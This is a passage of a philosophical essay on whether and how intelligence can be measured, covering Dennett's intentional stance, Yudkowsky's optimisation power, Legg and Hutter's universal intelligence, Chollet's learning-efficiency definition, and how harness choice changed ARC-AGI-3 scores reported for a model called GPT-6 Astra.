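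One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that a player who chooses his moves at random is just as unpredictable. The more his moves surprise his opponent, the surer she can be of beating him. The objection seems right. A surprising move should raise an observer's confidence in a player only if the observer already has good evidence, such as a long record of wins, that the player is strong. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between the "creative unpredictability" of intelligence and the "noisy unpredictability" of a random number generator. An observer too weak to judge the moves can see this difference only in the results.

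Yudkowsky also imagined a machine that chooses each chess move at random, using the probabilities he would assign to Kasparov's possible moves in that position. He would assign the same probabilities to the machine's moves as to Kasparov's, but he would bet heavily on Kasparov to beat the machine.

Another reader replied that the machine would never make a move that Kasparov would never make, because Yudkowsky would have given such a move no chance. This is fair for the most obvious blunders, but a weak player cannot always tell a terrible move from a brilliant one, so he has to give some chance to moves that a champion would reject. If the machine has a 5 per cent chance of a losing blunder on each move, it will get through a forty-move game without one only about 13 per cent of the time.

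So the observer knows that Kasparov chooses his moves to win and is good at it, and this knowledge isn't part of the observer's opinions about single moves.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described this kind of prediction well before Yudkowsky. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three stances for predicting what something will do. Someone taking the physical stance works out the result from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers designed it to do. For example, almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want,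 and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

For example, suppose a listener hears Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and then tell him to pick up some wine on the way. The listener predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Dennett imagines Martians who are good enough at physics to predict the same thing from the motions of particles. They would have to calculate, among much else, how the car avoids a collision by slowing down at a junction five miles away, which the listener knows nothing about. If the Martians had never thought of people as having beliefs and wants, the listener's success would look like magic to them.

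The Martians can predict every event, but Dennett argues that they would still miss "something perfectly objective". Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares by telephone. They can predict each movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they may not notice that the market would have carried on in just the same way if he had used other words or a different broker had placed the order. Similarly, a complete record of the drive to the airport lists every turn, but it doesn't show that the friend would have arrived by another route if he had started from another house.

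Dennett thinks people are free to take the intentional stance towards anything they like, but whether it works is an objective fact. His example is the lectern he was speaking from. He could describe it as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but everyone already knew that, so it adds no predictive power.

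In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this idea more precise with information theory. He considers a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If every row is ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, that rule describes the picture in far fewer bits. If nine dots break the rule, adding a list of exceptions, at about ten bits each, still saves most of the 900 bits. If the dots are completely random, no shorter description exists. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it.

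Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell turns off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, so anyone who applies it can predict the future perfectly. Mathematicians have shown that some arrangement of cells would work as a general-purpose computer, which could run a chess program. Dennett cites an estimate that such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells.

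Someone who watched these cells and knew the rule would probably see only flickering. But if they guessed that the cells contained a chess program, they could predict what came next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. They would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly. Dennett thinks that avoiding so much calculation can justify many errors. The example seems meant for critics who say that only the physical description is real, since the observer already has a complete physical description.

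The intentional stance is useful in chess, where Dennett estimates that it can usually rule out about ninety per cent of the legal moves. But it doesn't distinguish Kasparov from Mr. G, because both want to win and both avoid obvious blunders. An observer who also believes that Kasparov is more intelligent can expect him to find good moves that Mr. G will miss, and perhaps that the observer would miss too, and so to have a better chance of winning.

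Philosophers still disagree about how real Dennett's patterns are. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far the account commits Dennett to realism, and proposes that if a physical system really has a pattern, a short program should be able to interpret the system as having it. This test would presumably rule out using an enormous table to match the molecules of a wall to the moves of a chess game, because a program containing the table would not be short. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, worried more about excessive strictness. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he wrote that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that critics destroy them unfairly by demanding a definition that settles every conceivable case.

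Dennett thinks there is no reasonable doubt that the stance picks out a real pattern in people's behaviour. He thinks the separate claim that the brain contains a matching pattern, such as a stored sentence for each belief, could well be false. His easy answer to why the stance works on people is that evolution designed them to be fairly rational, but he writes that "we just do not know" how the machinery inside them makes this possible.

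### Pinballs and thermostats

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the Kasparov example. The reader pointed out that a pinball player cannot calculate the ball's path off all the bumpers but knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and that this does not make gravity intelligent.

Suppose that, in a simplified machine, the ball falls through tubes and goes left or right at random at each fork. Someone who knows where the tubes lead and the odds at each fork can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without reference to any goal. Yudkowsky's odds for Kasparov's moves, however, don't let him work out that Kasparov will win. This difference depends on how little Yudkowsky knows, because someone who knew Kasparov's true odds in every possible position could in principle calculate his results in the same way.

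The better reply is to give the machine a fault that lets the ball get stuck halfway down. The ball then stays there, because it never climbs a little in order to fall further. William James made the same point in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings flying towards a magnet will press against a card placed in the way and never go round it, whereas Romeo will climb a wall to reach Juliet.

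A reader who knew control theory raised a more serious problem, the thermostat. If he sets his thermostat to 20 °C, he can predict the temperature of the room for as long as he likes, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. He can predict the result without being able to predict the actions, just as Yudkowsky can with the airport and with Kasparov, and he calls this "an entirely unmysterious fact about control systems". He adds that an observer can recognise a control system even in a black box, because the result stays the same while the actions vary.

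This objection succeeds. A steady result from varying actions is good evidence of control, but control is much more common than intelligence, and few people would call a thermostat intelligent. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by preferring the term "optimization process", which for him also covers natural selection. He thought "intelligence" was too narrow for the situations he was describing.

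The driver and the thermostat respond differently when the usual means fail. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps switching it on while the room gets colder. If someone leaves a hot lamp next to the sensor, the thermostat keeps the sensor at 20 °C while the rest of the room gets cold. But if the driver finds a bridge closed, he looks for another one, and if the car breaks down, he calls a taxi, even though he may never have done either on that journey before. Yudkowsky's passenger hasn't seen any of this, though. A driver who knew only one route to the airport, and followed it out of habit, would also have got him there.

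Dennett describes how someone could improve a thermostat step by step. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train just as well. Suppose it gets a camera that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. Then it learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and to check the draughtproofing. With each addition, it can respond to more changes, but there are fewer other jobs it could do without alteration. Dennett sees no point at which the thermostat suddenly starts to have real beliefs. The same is probably true of intelligence, so it may be more useful to ask how many kinds of disruption a system can handle than whether it is intelligent.

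Observers can test this by interfering. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre studied wasps that leave a paralysed cricket at the entrance of their burrow, go inside to inspect the burrow, and then come out and drag the cricket in, which looks like foresight. When Fabre moved the cricket a short way off during the inspection, the wasp brought it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again. He repeated this about forty times with the same wasp, and she never skipped the inspection. Many later writers stopped there, and the experiment became a favourite example of mindless routine. But in another colony Fabre found wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions, so the result depends on which wasps are tested.

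### "It won because it is intelligent"

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a would-be doctor why opium makes people sleep. He answers, in comic Latin, that it contains a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. The joke is that this answer delights the examiners, although it only restates in grander words what they asked him to explain.

The pseudonymous writer XiXiDu made the same complaint about intelligence in *The Futility of Intelligence* and proposed two tests. The first is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses anything. Someone might claim that an artificial intelligence will use its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and take over the world. If we delete the mention of superhuman intelligence, we seem to learn just as much from the claim. The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". If someone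 says that a machine will gain control of physical equipment through superior magic, we know as much about how it will do so as if they had said "superior intelligence".

The deletion test works partly because of the sentence XiXiDu chose. As one reader pointed out, the sentence already gives the method, so "intelligence" adds nothing. Suppose instead that the machine takes over by doing something no human could foresee. Hardly any of the countless unforeseeable things it could do would give it control of the world, so it needs some way of finding the few that would, and "intelligence" is a name for that. Similarly, saying only that Kasparov will make chess moves nobody expects gives no reason to expect him to win, because a random player would do the same.

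The magic test fails for a related reason. Intelligence can help only where there is something to work out, so someone who explains Kasparov's wins by intelligence should expect him to have no advantage at roulette. They should also expect him to play worse chess when he is drunk or has only one second per move. Someone who explains the wins by magic has no reason to expect any of this.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who then wrote as Yvain, replied to XiXiDu by comparing "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it is fast rules out a head start, cheating or rivals who weren't trying. Likewise, saying that General Robert E. Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out luck, larger numbers and better weapons. Scientists could explain the cheetah's speed further by its muscles and metabolism, and Lee's intelligence, presumably, by his brain.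 But people don't always need the most basic explanation. A history of the First World War, for example, doesn't need to start with the electrons in the brain of Gavrilo Princip, who shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

Alexander's defence even helps Molière's candidate a little. "It contains a dormitive virtue" rules out other causes of the patient's sleep, such as tiredness. It places the cause in the opium, where the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner found it early in the nineteenth century when he isolated morphine. The answer is useless as an explanation of how opium works, but it would be a true and informative answer to the question of whether the opium was responsible.

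Such an explanation does become empty if success is part of the definition of intelligence. Humphrey (1976), in *Social Function of Intellect*, quotes the psychologist Alice Heim's definition of intelligence as the ability to grasp the essentials of a situation and respond appropriately. If "appropriately" means "adaptively", then intelligence is useful to an animal by definition, and biologists have nothing left to explain. Similarly, if "intelligent" just means "tends to win", Lee's intelligence doesn't explain why he tended to win. The explanation needs evidence of his intelligence other than his victories. An explanation based on speed also needs independent evidence, but this is easy to get because anyone can time the cheetah on another day.

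Dennett thinks that a predictive pattern also gives a causal explanation. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant window with the same sign in Tokyo. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York, where more passers-by can read it. Someone could test whether the meaning matters by changing the sign's words and its colour separately. Changing the words would affect the crowd much more, so in Dennett's view the meaning has a real effect, even though meanings don't appear in the laws of physics.

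One can do something similar with intelligence by keeping the person and changing the circumstances. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested this as a way to tell intelligence from wealth, because a change of surroundings can change a person's wealth but not his intelligence. One could give Lee the other army and see whether he or his old army kept winning. This isn't practical in war, but bridge players do it regularly. In duplicate bridge, different pairs play the same cards, so nobody can win a tournament just because of a good deal.

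Victories that follow a person from one situation to another show that something about him is responsible, but not that it is a single thing. In *Can IQ change?* (1998), the psychologist Michael Howe discusses evidence that people can raise their IQ about as easily as they can improve skills learned through experience. He argued that such evidence would fit the view that the abilities behind a test score are not especially fundamental.

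### The general who won four battles

To rule out luck, a person has to know how likely the same result would be by chance. One reader of *The Futility of Intelligence* described a general who wins four apparently even battles in a row, explains each victory at length and concludes that he is a genius. But if every battle were a coin toss, one in sixteen generals would have the same record.

Alexander replied that there is a 93 per cent chance that the general is skilled, if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with. He seems to have subtracted one sixteenth from one, which isn't quite the right calculation. Assume that a skilled general always wins, that an unskilled one wins half the time, and that p is the probability of skill before the battles. By Bayes' rule, the probability of skill after four wins is

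p / (p + (1 − p)/16).

If p is 50 per cent, the result is 16/17, or about 94 per cent, so Alexander was very close. But if only 1 per cent of generals are skilled, the result is about 14 per cent. Among a thousand generals, the ten skilled ones would all win their four battles. About 62 of the 990 unskilled ones would also win all four by luck, so a general with a perfect record is probably unskilled.

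The assumption that a skilled general always wins is also generous. If he wins only three-quarters of even battles, the two figures fall from 94 and 14 per cent to about 84 and 5 per cent. But on the original assumptions, even someone who started out 1 per cent confident that a general was skilled should be about 91 per cent confident after ten straight wins. Few generals fight ten even battles, but Kasparov played well over a thousand serious games, so people can be much more confident about him than about almost any general.

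People often lack a good starting figure, but they can sometimes work out how many successes luck would produce. According to a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who directed the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that if the two sides are evenly matched, one general in thirty-two will win five in a row by chance, which is about three in a hundred. If these figures were right, Groves's definition would give no reason to think any of the generals were skilled.

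The reader who described the victorious general gave a similar example from finance. An investment company can start many funds, quietly close the failures and advertise the survivors. If it starts 64 funds and each has an even chance of beating the market in any year, about four will beat it four years running, and their managers will have explanations for their success. A general's victory would be better evidence if he had correctly said in advance how he would win, because lucky guesses rarely get the details right. It would also help to know whether other generals thought his tactics were brilliant or stupid.

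### Narrow skill and the size of an advantage

The same reader argued that even if the general really is skilled, he might be good only at war. Generalship and chess have little knowledge in common, so someone who is excellent at one may be ordinary at the other. If the general is good only at war, "he won because he is good at tactics" would be a better explanation than "he won because he is intelligent", and a description of the tactics would be better still.

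Alexander answered that a dog would make a terrible general, and so, to a lesser degree, would a chimpanzee or a five-year-old child. They would also be terrible at chess, mathematics, politics and cooking. Reading Clausewitz's *On War* to a dog would not make it a better general. Human beings didn't evolve one ability for chess and another for submarine warfare, so he thinks some general ability explains why they beat dogs at both. He expects the advantage to continue above the human level.

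His comparison is good evidence that human beings have some general advantage over dogs, but much weaker evidence about two experienced generals, who differ far less. His opponent doubted his extrapolation beyond human beings, because she thought each further gain in intelligence might bring less than the last. Another reader replied with studies in which people's income kept rising with IQ up to the top of the scale. That counts against her doubt in the case of people, though income is only one kind of success and the scale doesn't go far.

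The size of the advantage also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the right replies will always draw with Kasparov. Draughts is the same in principle. In 2007 computer scientists at the University of Alberta showed that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so someone who could look up the right moves could avoid losing to any opponent, however intelligent. Nobody knows how much of war, business or science is like this.

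In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, XiXiDu granted that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but objected that it gives no indication of how likely an artificial intelligence is to have an advantage or how large the advantage would be. He compared the word to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. According to Ronald Moore, a former writer for the series, the writers put "tech" in the script whenever they needed to solve a problem in the plot, and science consultants later replaced it with technical language.

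The comparison is unfair, because a scriptwriter can make "tech" solve any problem he likes, whereas Kasparov can lose. One reader replied that a vague answer can still have meaning. Telling a man who is looking for his keys that they exist is no use to him, but he would certainly want to know if they didn't. Still, XiXiDu's main objection is correct, and it applies to "fast" as well. Someone who knows only that a cheetah is fast can't work out how far ahead of a man it will finish, but this is easy to calculate from their speeds. If the cheetah runs at a steady 25 metres per second and the man at 10, the cheetah covers 100 metres in 4 seconds and wins by 60 metres.

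Elo's ratings do the same for chess, but Kasparov's rating doesn't predict how well he would command an army. A general measure of intelligence would have to apply to both. Yudkowsky tries to provide one with optimisation power, which measures how few of the possible outcomes would have been at least as good as the one achieved.

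## Measuring intelligence without naming its parts

Coulomb could calculate the force between two charged balls without knowing what charge consists of. Yudkowsky's optimisation power is an attempt to define a similar quantity for intelligence. To calculate it, an observer needs a list of the possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best, but doesn't need to know how the system that achieved the outcome works.

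### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's own ranking, as the one it achieved. Dividing this by the number of all possible outcomes gives the chance that a random choice would have done as well. These chances are often tiny, so he converts them into bits:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes).

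For example, suppose a driver could leave his passenger at any of 1,024 places in a city, and the best 4 are the airport terminals. If he reaches a terminal, he has achieved one of the best 4 outcomes in 1,024, which is 1 in 256, or 8 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target. *Optimization*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, uses the example of 20 bits, a target of about one in a million.

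The general who won four even battles in a row scores 4 bits, but the score has the same weakness as his record, because it doesn't account for how rare skilled generals are. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if we know any optimiser would score at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimiser was at work, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

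The score also depends on how the observer counts outcomes. If the observer lists each terminal's 64 doors separately but still counts each of the other 1,020 places as one outcome, then 256 of the 1,276 outcomes are good, or about one in five. The same drive to the same terminal now scores only about 2.3 bits.

The obvious remedy is to assign probabilities to the outcomes instead of counting them, which Yudkowsky's definition allows. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review, uses the probability of an outcome at least this good if the system had not acted. Splitting a terminal into 64 doors then divides its probability among them, so the driver's score stays at 8 bits.

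The optimisation power score depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the discussion of the review, someone gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room had only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. In a house where somebody else tidies the room one day in four, it would score only 2 bits. Some readers objected that length is a property of the object, whereas optimisation power seemed to depend partly on the observer's beliefs. The reply was that an experiment could replace those beliefs, by setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens.

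That works for robots and rooms, but "without Kasparov" is harder to define in chess, because someone has to play in his place. If the substitute is a club player who would beat Mr. G once in a thousand games, Kasparov's win is worth about 10 bits. If the substitute is as good as Mr. G, the win is worth 1 bit, again ignoring draws.

### The song and the bank password

Another of Yudkowsky's readers compared two tasks that each require a system to produce a string of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings are correct and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings would qualify, so success scores less, even though the task is much harder than the first, which a beginner could program in a few lines.

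Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and so don't notice the work of inventing that program. A mind that could only try strings at random and learn whether each was right would find the first task harder. He can also imagine a mind that sings MP3 files easily and struggles with the repeated bits. He thinks impressiveness is a more complicated notion that people should build out of optimisation power.

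The reply is consistent, but it means that the score measures the size of the target and reveals little about the ability needed to hit it. A program that has to print the lowest number it can will print 0. This scores about 33 bits if its printer takes ten digits and about 66 if it takes twenty, although the program has done nothing cleverer. A capable machine can also score low if its goal is modest. Another reader imagined a machine whose only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It could vaporise the coin and then search the universe to check that the coin was gone, and it would still score no more than about 1 bit.

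The bits also add up over separate tasks. A machine that solves Rubik's cubes scores about 65 bits for each one, since only one of some 43 quintillion positions is solved. After ten cubes it has scored 650 bits, but it is no better at solving cubes than before. A reader who noticed this suggested calling the total "optimization pressure exerted" and measuring the system's power by the average score it can expect. This seems a sensible fix. The total is a real quantity, but like the joules a battery has delivered so far, it is a poor guide to what the system can do.

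A harder case is a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about many things he wants that Einstein could not, so he has more optimisation power than Einstein. The reader who raised this case ruled out the easy reply that he has only gained strength or status, because his advantage comes from actions that he can think of and Einstein can't, most of which require logging in to the account.

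### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

*Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Yudkowsky therefore doesn't claim that raw bits of optimization in a single field measure intelligence, because the optimization must also be efficient and work across domains.

The first is efficiency. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if time and resources don't matter, the best method is usually to try everything. Suppose two burglars face a safe with a million combinations. One tries them in order and needs about half a million attempts, while the other listens to the lock and needs twenty. Both score about 20 bits for opening the safe. Yudkowsky proposes dividing the bits by the resources used, which gives the second burglar 1 bit per attempt and the first about 0.00004. For the same reason, he calls natural selection stupid by human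 standards. It produced the butterfly, which engineers still can't build, but it used millions of species and an immense amount of time.

The second condition is range. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else.

A test of range doesn't rule out the fool with the password, because he can pay people to build dams and hives and to teach him chess. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem early in the discussion, when he asked how Yudkowsky would distinguish intelligence from wealth and power. The fool has to be ruled out by efficiency instead. If we count money as a resource, his efficiency may be low, because he spent a fortune to get what he wanted. But his real advantage is that he knows the password, and if we count knowledge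 as a resource too, we should presumably count Einstein's knowledge of physics against him.

Hanson also thought that dividing by "resources" made little sense because resources come in many kinds. If the listening device cost £1,000 and the patient burglar spent nothing, the patient burglar scores higher in bits per pound. Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky use a production function, an economist's formula for how output changes with each input. The hard part would then be deciding which inputs to call intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that economists can let the market price outputs, but an artificial intelligence that designs a new drug has to judge the drug's value for itself, and might find a way to reach its goals without money.

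Both seem right, but neither supplies a unit. There is also no rule for counting domains. Someone could count chess as one domain or count each opening separately, much as the airport could be counted as 4 outcomes or 256.

### Later proposals and an impossibility result

Yudkowsky's measure also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and worth 0, 3 and 4 to the system. A plan certain to produce the middle outcome scores about 0.58 bits. A plan with an even chance of the best and the worst scores 0.79 bits on average. The second plan has more optimisation power, although it is worth 2 on average and the first is worth 3.

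To avoid this, a measure has to use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the system wants it. But these numbers, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines a proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, who showed that maximising utility is equivalent to minimising the length, in bits, of a certain description. But one bit equals one unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

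The review also tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. This makes the score depend on an outcome that may never happen. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, achieving the best one scores about 0.14 bits. Adding a fourth outcome that has no chance of happening, but would be worth minus a million, raises the score to about 1.58 bits. (The review claims that such an outcome would push the score towards zero, but by its own formula the score moves towards Yudkowsky's original figure.)

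Three months later, the same researchers listed what they wanted from a measure. A small change in the situation should change the score only slightly. The score should not depend on the zero or unit chosen for utility. A system that leaves average utility unchanged should score zero, and one that raises it more should score higher. The score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its possible results.

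They proved that any measure that meets these conditions is just average utility, rescaled so that the default is zero. Such a measure would be nearly useless for their purpose, because they had hoped for something like Claude Shannon's measure of information, which let people see things about messages that nobody had seen in the probabilities alone. The proof does not quite rule out a measure like Shannon's, since an ingenious choice of scale might still be informative, and the researchers called the proof only moderately strong evidence against the project.

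One option is to drop the last condition. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested measuring the smallest change to the default probabilities that would do at least as well as the system did. If an action makes a fair coin land heads nine times in ten, it scores about 0.74 bits. This measure meets all the other conditions, but it gives an infinite score to anyone who makes heads certain, even by turning the coin over by hand.

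### Universal intelligence

A measure that covers many tasks needs a rule for how much each task counts. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg had collected 71 definitions of intelligence. Yudkowsky complains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists are "mere black boxes containing human parts", presumably because they explain intelligence by other human abilities that need explaining just as much. Legg and Hutter's own summary was that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned this into a formula:

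Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π).

Here π is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and acts. Each μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game of chess or a pair of buttons, one of which gives a reward. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer program could simulate. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which we can take to be between 0 and 1. The goal is part of the environment, because the environment determines what is rewarded.

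K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about one millionth. An agent that does perfectly in a single 10-bit environment therefore gains slightly more than one that does perfectly in a thousand 20-bit environments.

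*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that a measure of intelligence can't give all environments equal weight, because there are infinitely many of them. Equal weights would also be useless, because for every environment that rewards pressing the left button there is another that rewards pressing the right one, and any agent's successes and failures would cancel out. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, so an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on their measure.

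This account is fully mathematical, since the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". It also handles the ten-million-bit string, because success at one simple task adds only a fixed amount to the score, however long the string is. A bank password adds almost nothing to the fool's score, because it helps in very few environments.

The drawback of this generality is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. The agent with the highest score is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, describes a later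 version of the measure that people could use in practice.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the measure is biased towards simple environments, because an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex. This may overstate the bias, since there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights can add up. Still, success in any one of them hardly affects the score, and a real war or economy would probably need a program of far more than 100 bits.

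### The choice of reference machine

The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the programming language. So Legg and Hutter's formula requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer used to measure the programs' lengths.

For many purposes, the choice of machine is harmless. An interpreter of fixed length lets one machine run programs written for another, so changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits and the shortest description of some object takes a billion, the difference is trivial. But the formula for intelligence uses K as an exponent, so a shift of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and a shift of 1,000 bits can change it by a factor with 302 digits.

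Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". The measure can go badly wrong. Suppose that on some reference machine the one-bit program "0" simulates a world that gives full reward to any agent whose first action is to press the left button, and no reward to any other agent. All other programs begin with 1. This world then has a weight of ½, and all the other worlds together have a weight of at most ½. A device that only ever presses the left button scores at least ½, while an agent that masters every other world but starts by pressing the right button scores at most ½.

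Nobody would seriously choose this machine, and the natural reply is to choose a simple one. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Legg and Hutter suggested a rule for doing so, such as taking the universal machine with the fewest internal states. But Shannon showed in 1956 that a universal machine needs only two states if it can use enough different symbols, and only two symbols if it has enough states. Someone therefore has to decide whether to minimise states or symbols, and nothing about intelligence determines that choice.

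One could also reply that every measurement needs a convention, but a different reference machine can reverse the order of two agents. If physicists had chosen a unit a thousand times smaller than the coulomb, a body with twice the charge of another would still have twice the charge. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a similarly harmless convention, choosing symmetrical weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly ½. With different reference machines, however, two researchers could disagree about which agent is more intelligent and both be right.

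### Learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI-3 scores

In 2019, François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a programmer can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks were from what it had met before. If one person plays a new card game well after five hands and another needs five thousand, the first is more intelligent in this sense, even if they end up equally good.

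Chollet's approach handles the bank password better than anything so far, because he would count the password as something the fool already knew and give him no credit for using it. Einstein would get no credit for the physics he already knew either, but he could still score highly by learning something new quickly. Deep Blue would score close to zero because it could not learn another game.

Chollet and the businessman Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles that are meant to be new to them. Its ARC-AGI-3 test uses small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. It measures efficiency by comparing the number of actions a player takes on each level with the median for people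 who completed that level.

In September 2026 the foundation published results for GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but that explains very little of the gap, since the scores at the maximum setting were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent.

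Under the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on the reasoning setting. It scored 17.5 per cent on "low" and, oddly, 35.2 per cent with no reasoning. Under the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7 per cent.

ARC Prize defends both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares all models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people mixed the two, comparing Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9 per cent with the Standard score of 7.8 per cent for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between the models' Standard scores, 62.7 and 7.8 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

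Measuring a black box requires deciding what counts as part of it. Nobody would test a person's intelligence by wiping his memory between moves and leaving him only his notes, which is a reason to prefer the higher score. But we don't usually let one candidate bring equipment that the others lack. Chollet's definition doesn't settle whether the preserved reasoning is part of Astra or an aid to it.

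The comparison with people also depends on which resource is measured. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. Cost is harder to compare because the human figure depends on what is counted. The human players received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, but the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost about 0.067 cents. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second.

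Astra's result is still impressive, and Astra seems to have learned unfamiliar games quickly. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra matches human intelligence in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations in the world.

### Comparison with charge

Physicists can trust their value for the electron's charge partly because experiments with silver solutions and oil drops, which have little in common, give nearly the same number. Measures of intelligence don't agree like this. Deep Blue is more intelligent than a five-year-old child if we measure optimisation power at chess, but less intelligent by Chollet's definition. Nobody can calculate universal intelligence, but it would probably be higher for the child on most reference machines that people would actually choose.

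These may well be different quantities. The carpet and the car battery also rank in opposite order by charge and by potential, and physicists don't regard that as a failure. But physicists can measure each quantity in several ways, and the methods agree. The two harnesses were meant to measure one ability of one model on one set of games, and their scores at the same setting differed by about 36 percentage points.

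Faraday faced a similar mismatch between friction electricity and the electricity from Volta's battery, and traced it to the earlier experimenters' method. The gap between the two harnesses' scores probably also comes from method, since one harness discards reasoning that the other keeps. But there is no second test, like Faraday's iodine stain, to show which score reflects Astra's own ability.

Charges also add up, as Faraday showed with his pail. Bits of optimisation power add up over separate tasks, but nobody has found a way to add the intelligence of two people. Two chess players who consult each other don't play like one player with the sum of their ratings. Methods of measuring human intelligence agree to some extent, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But this doesn't show that a dog or a computer program belongs on the same scale.

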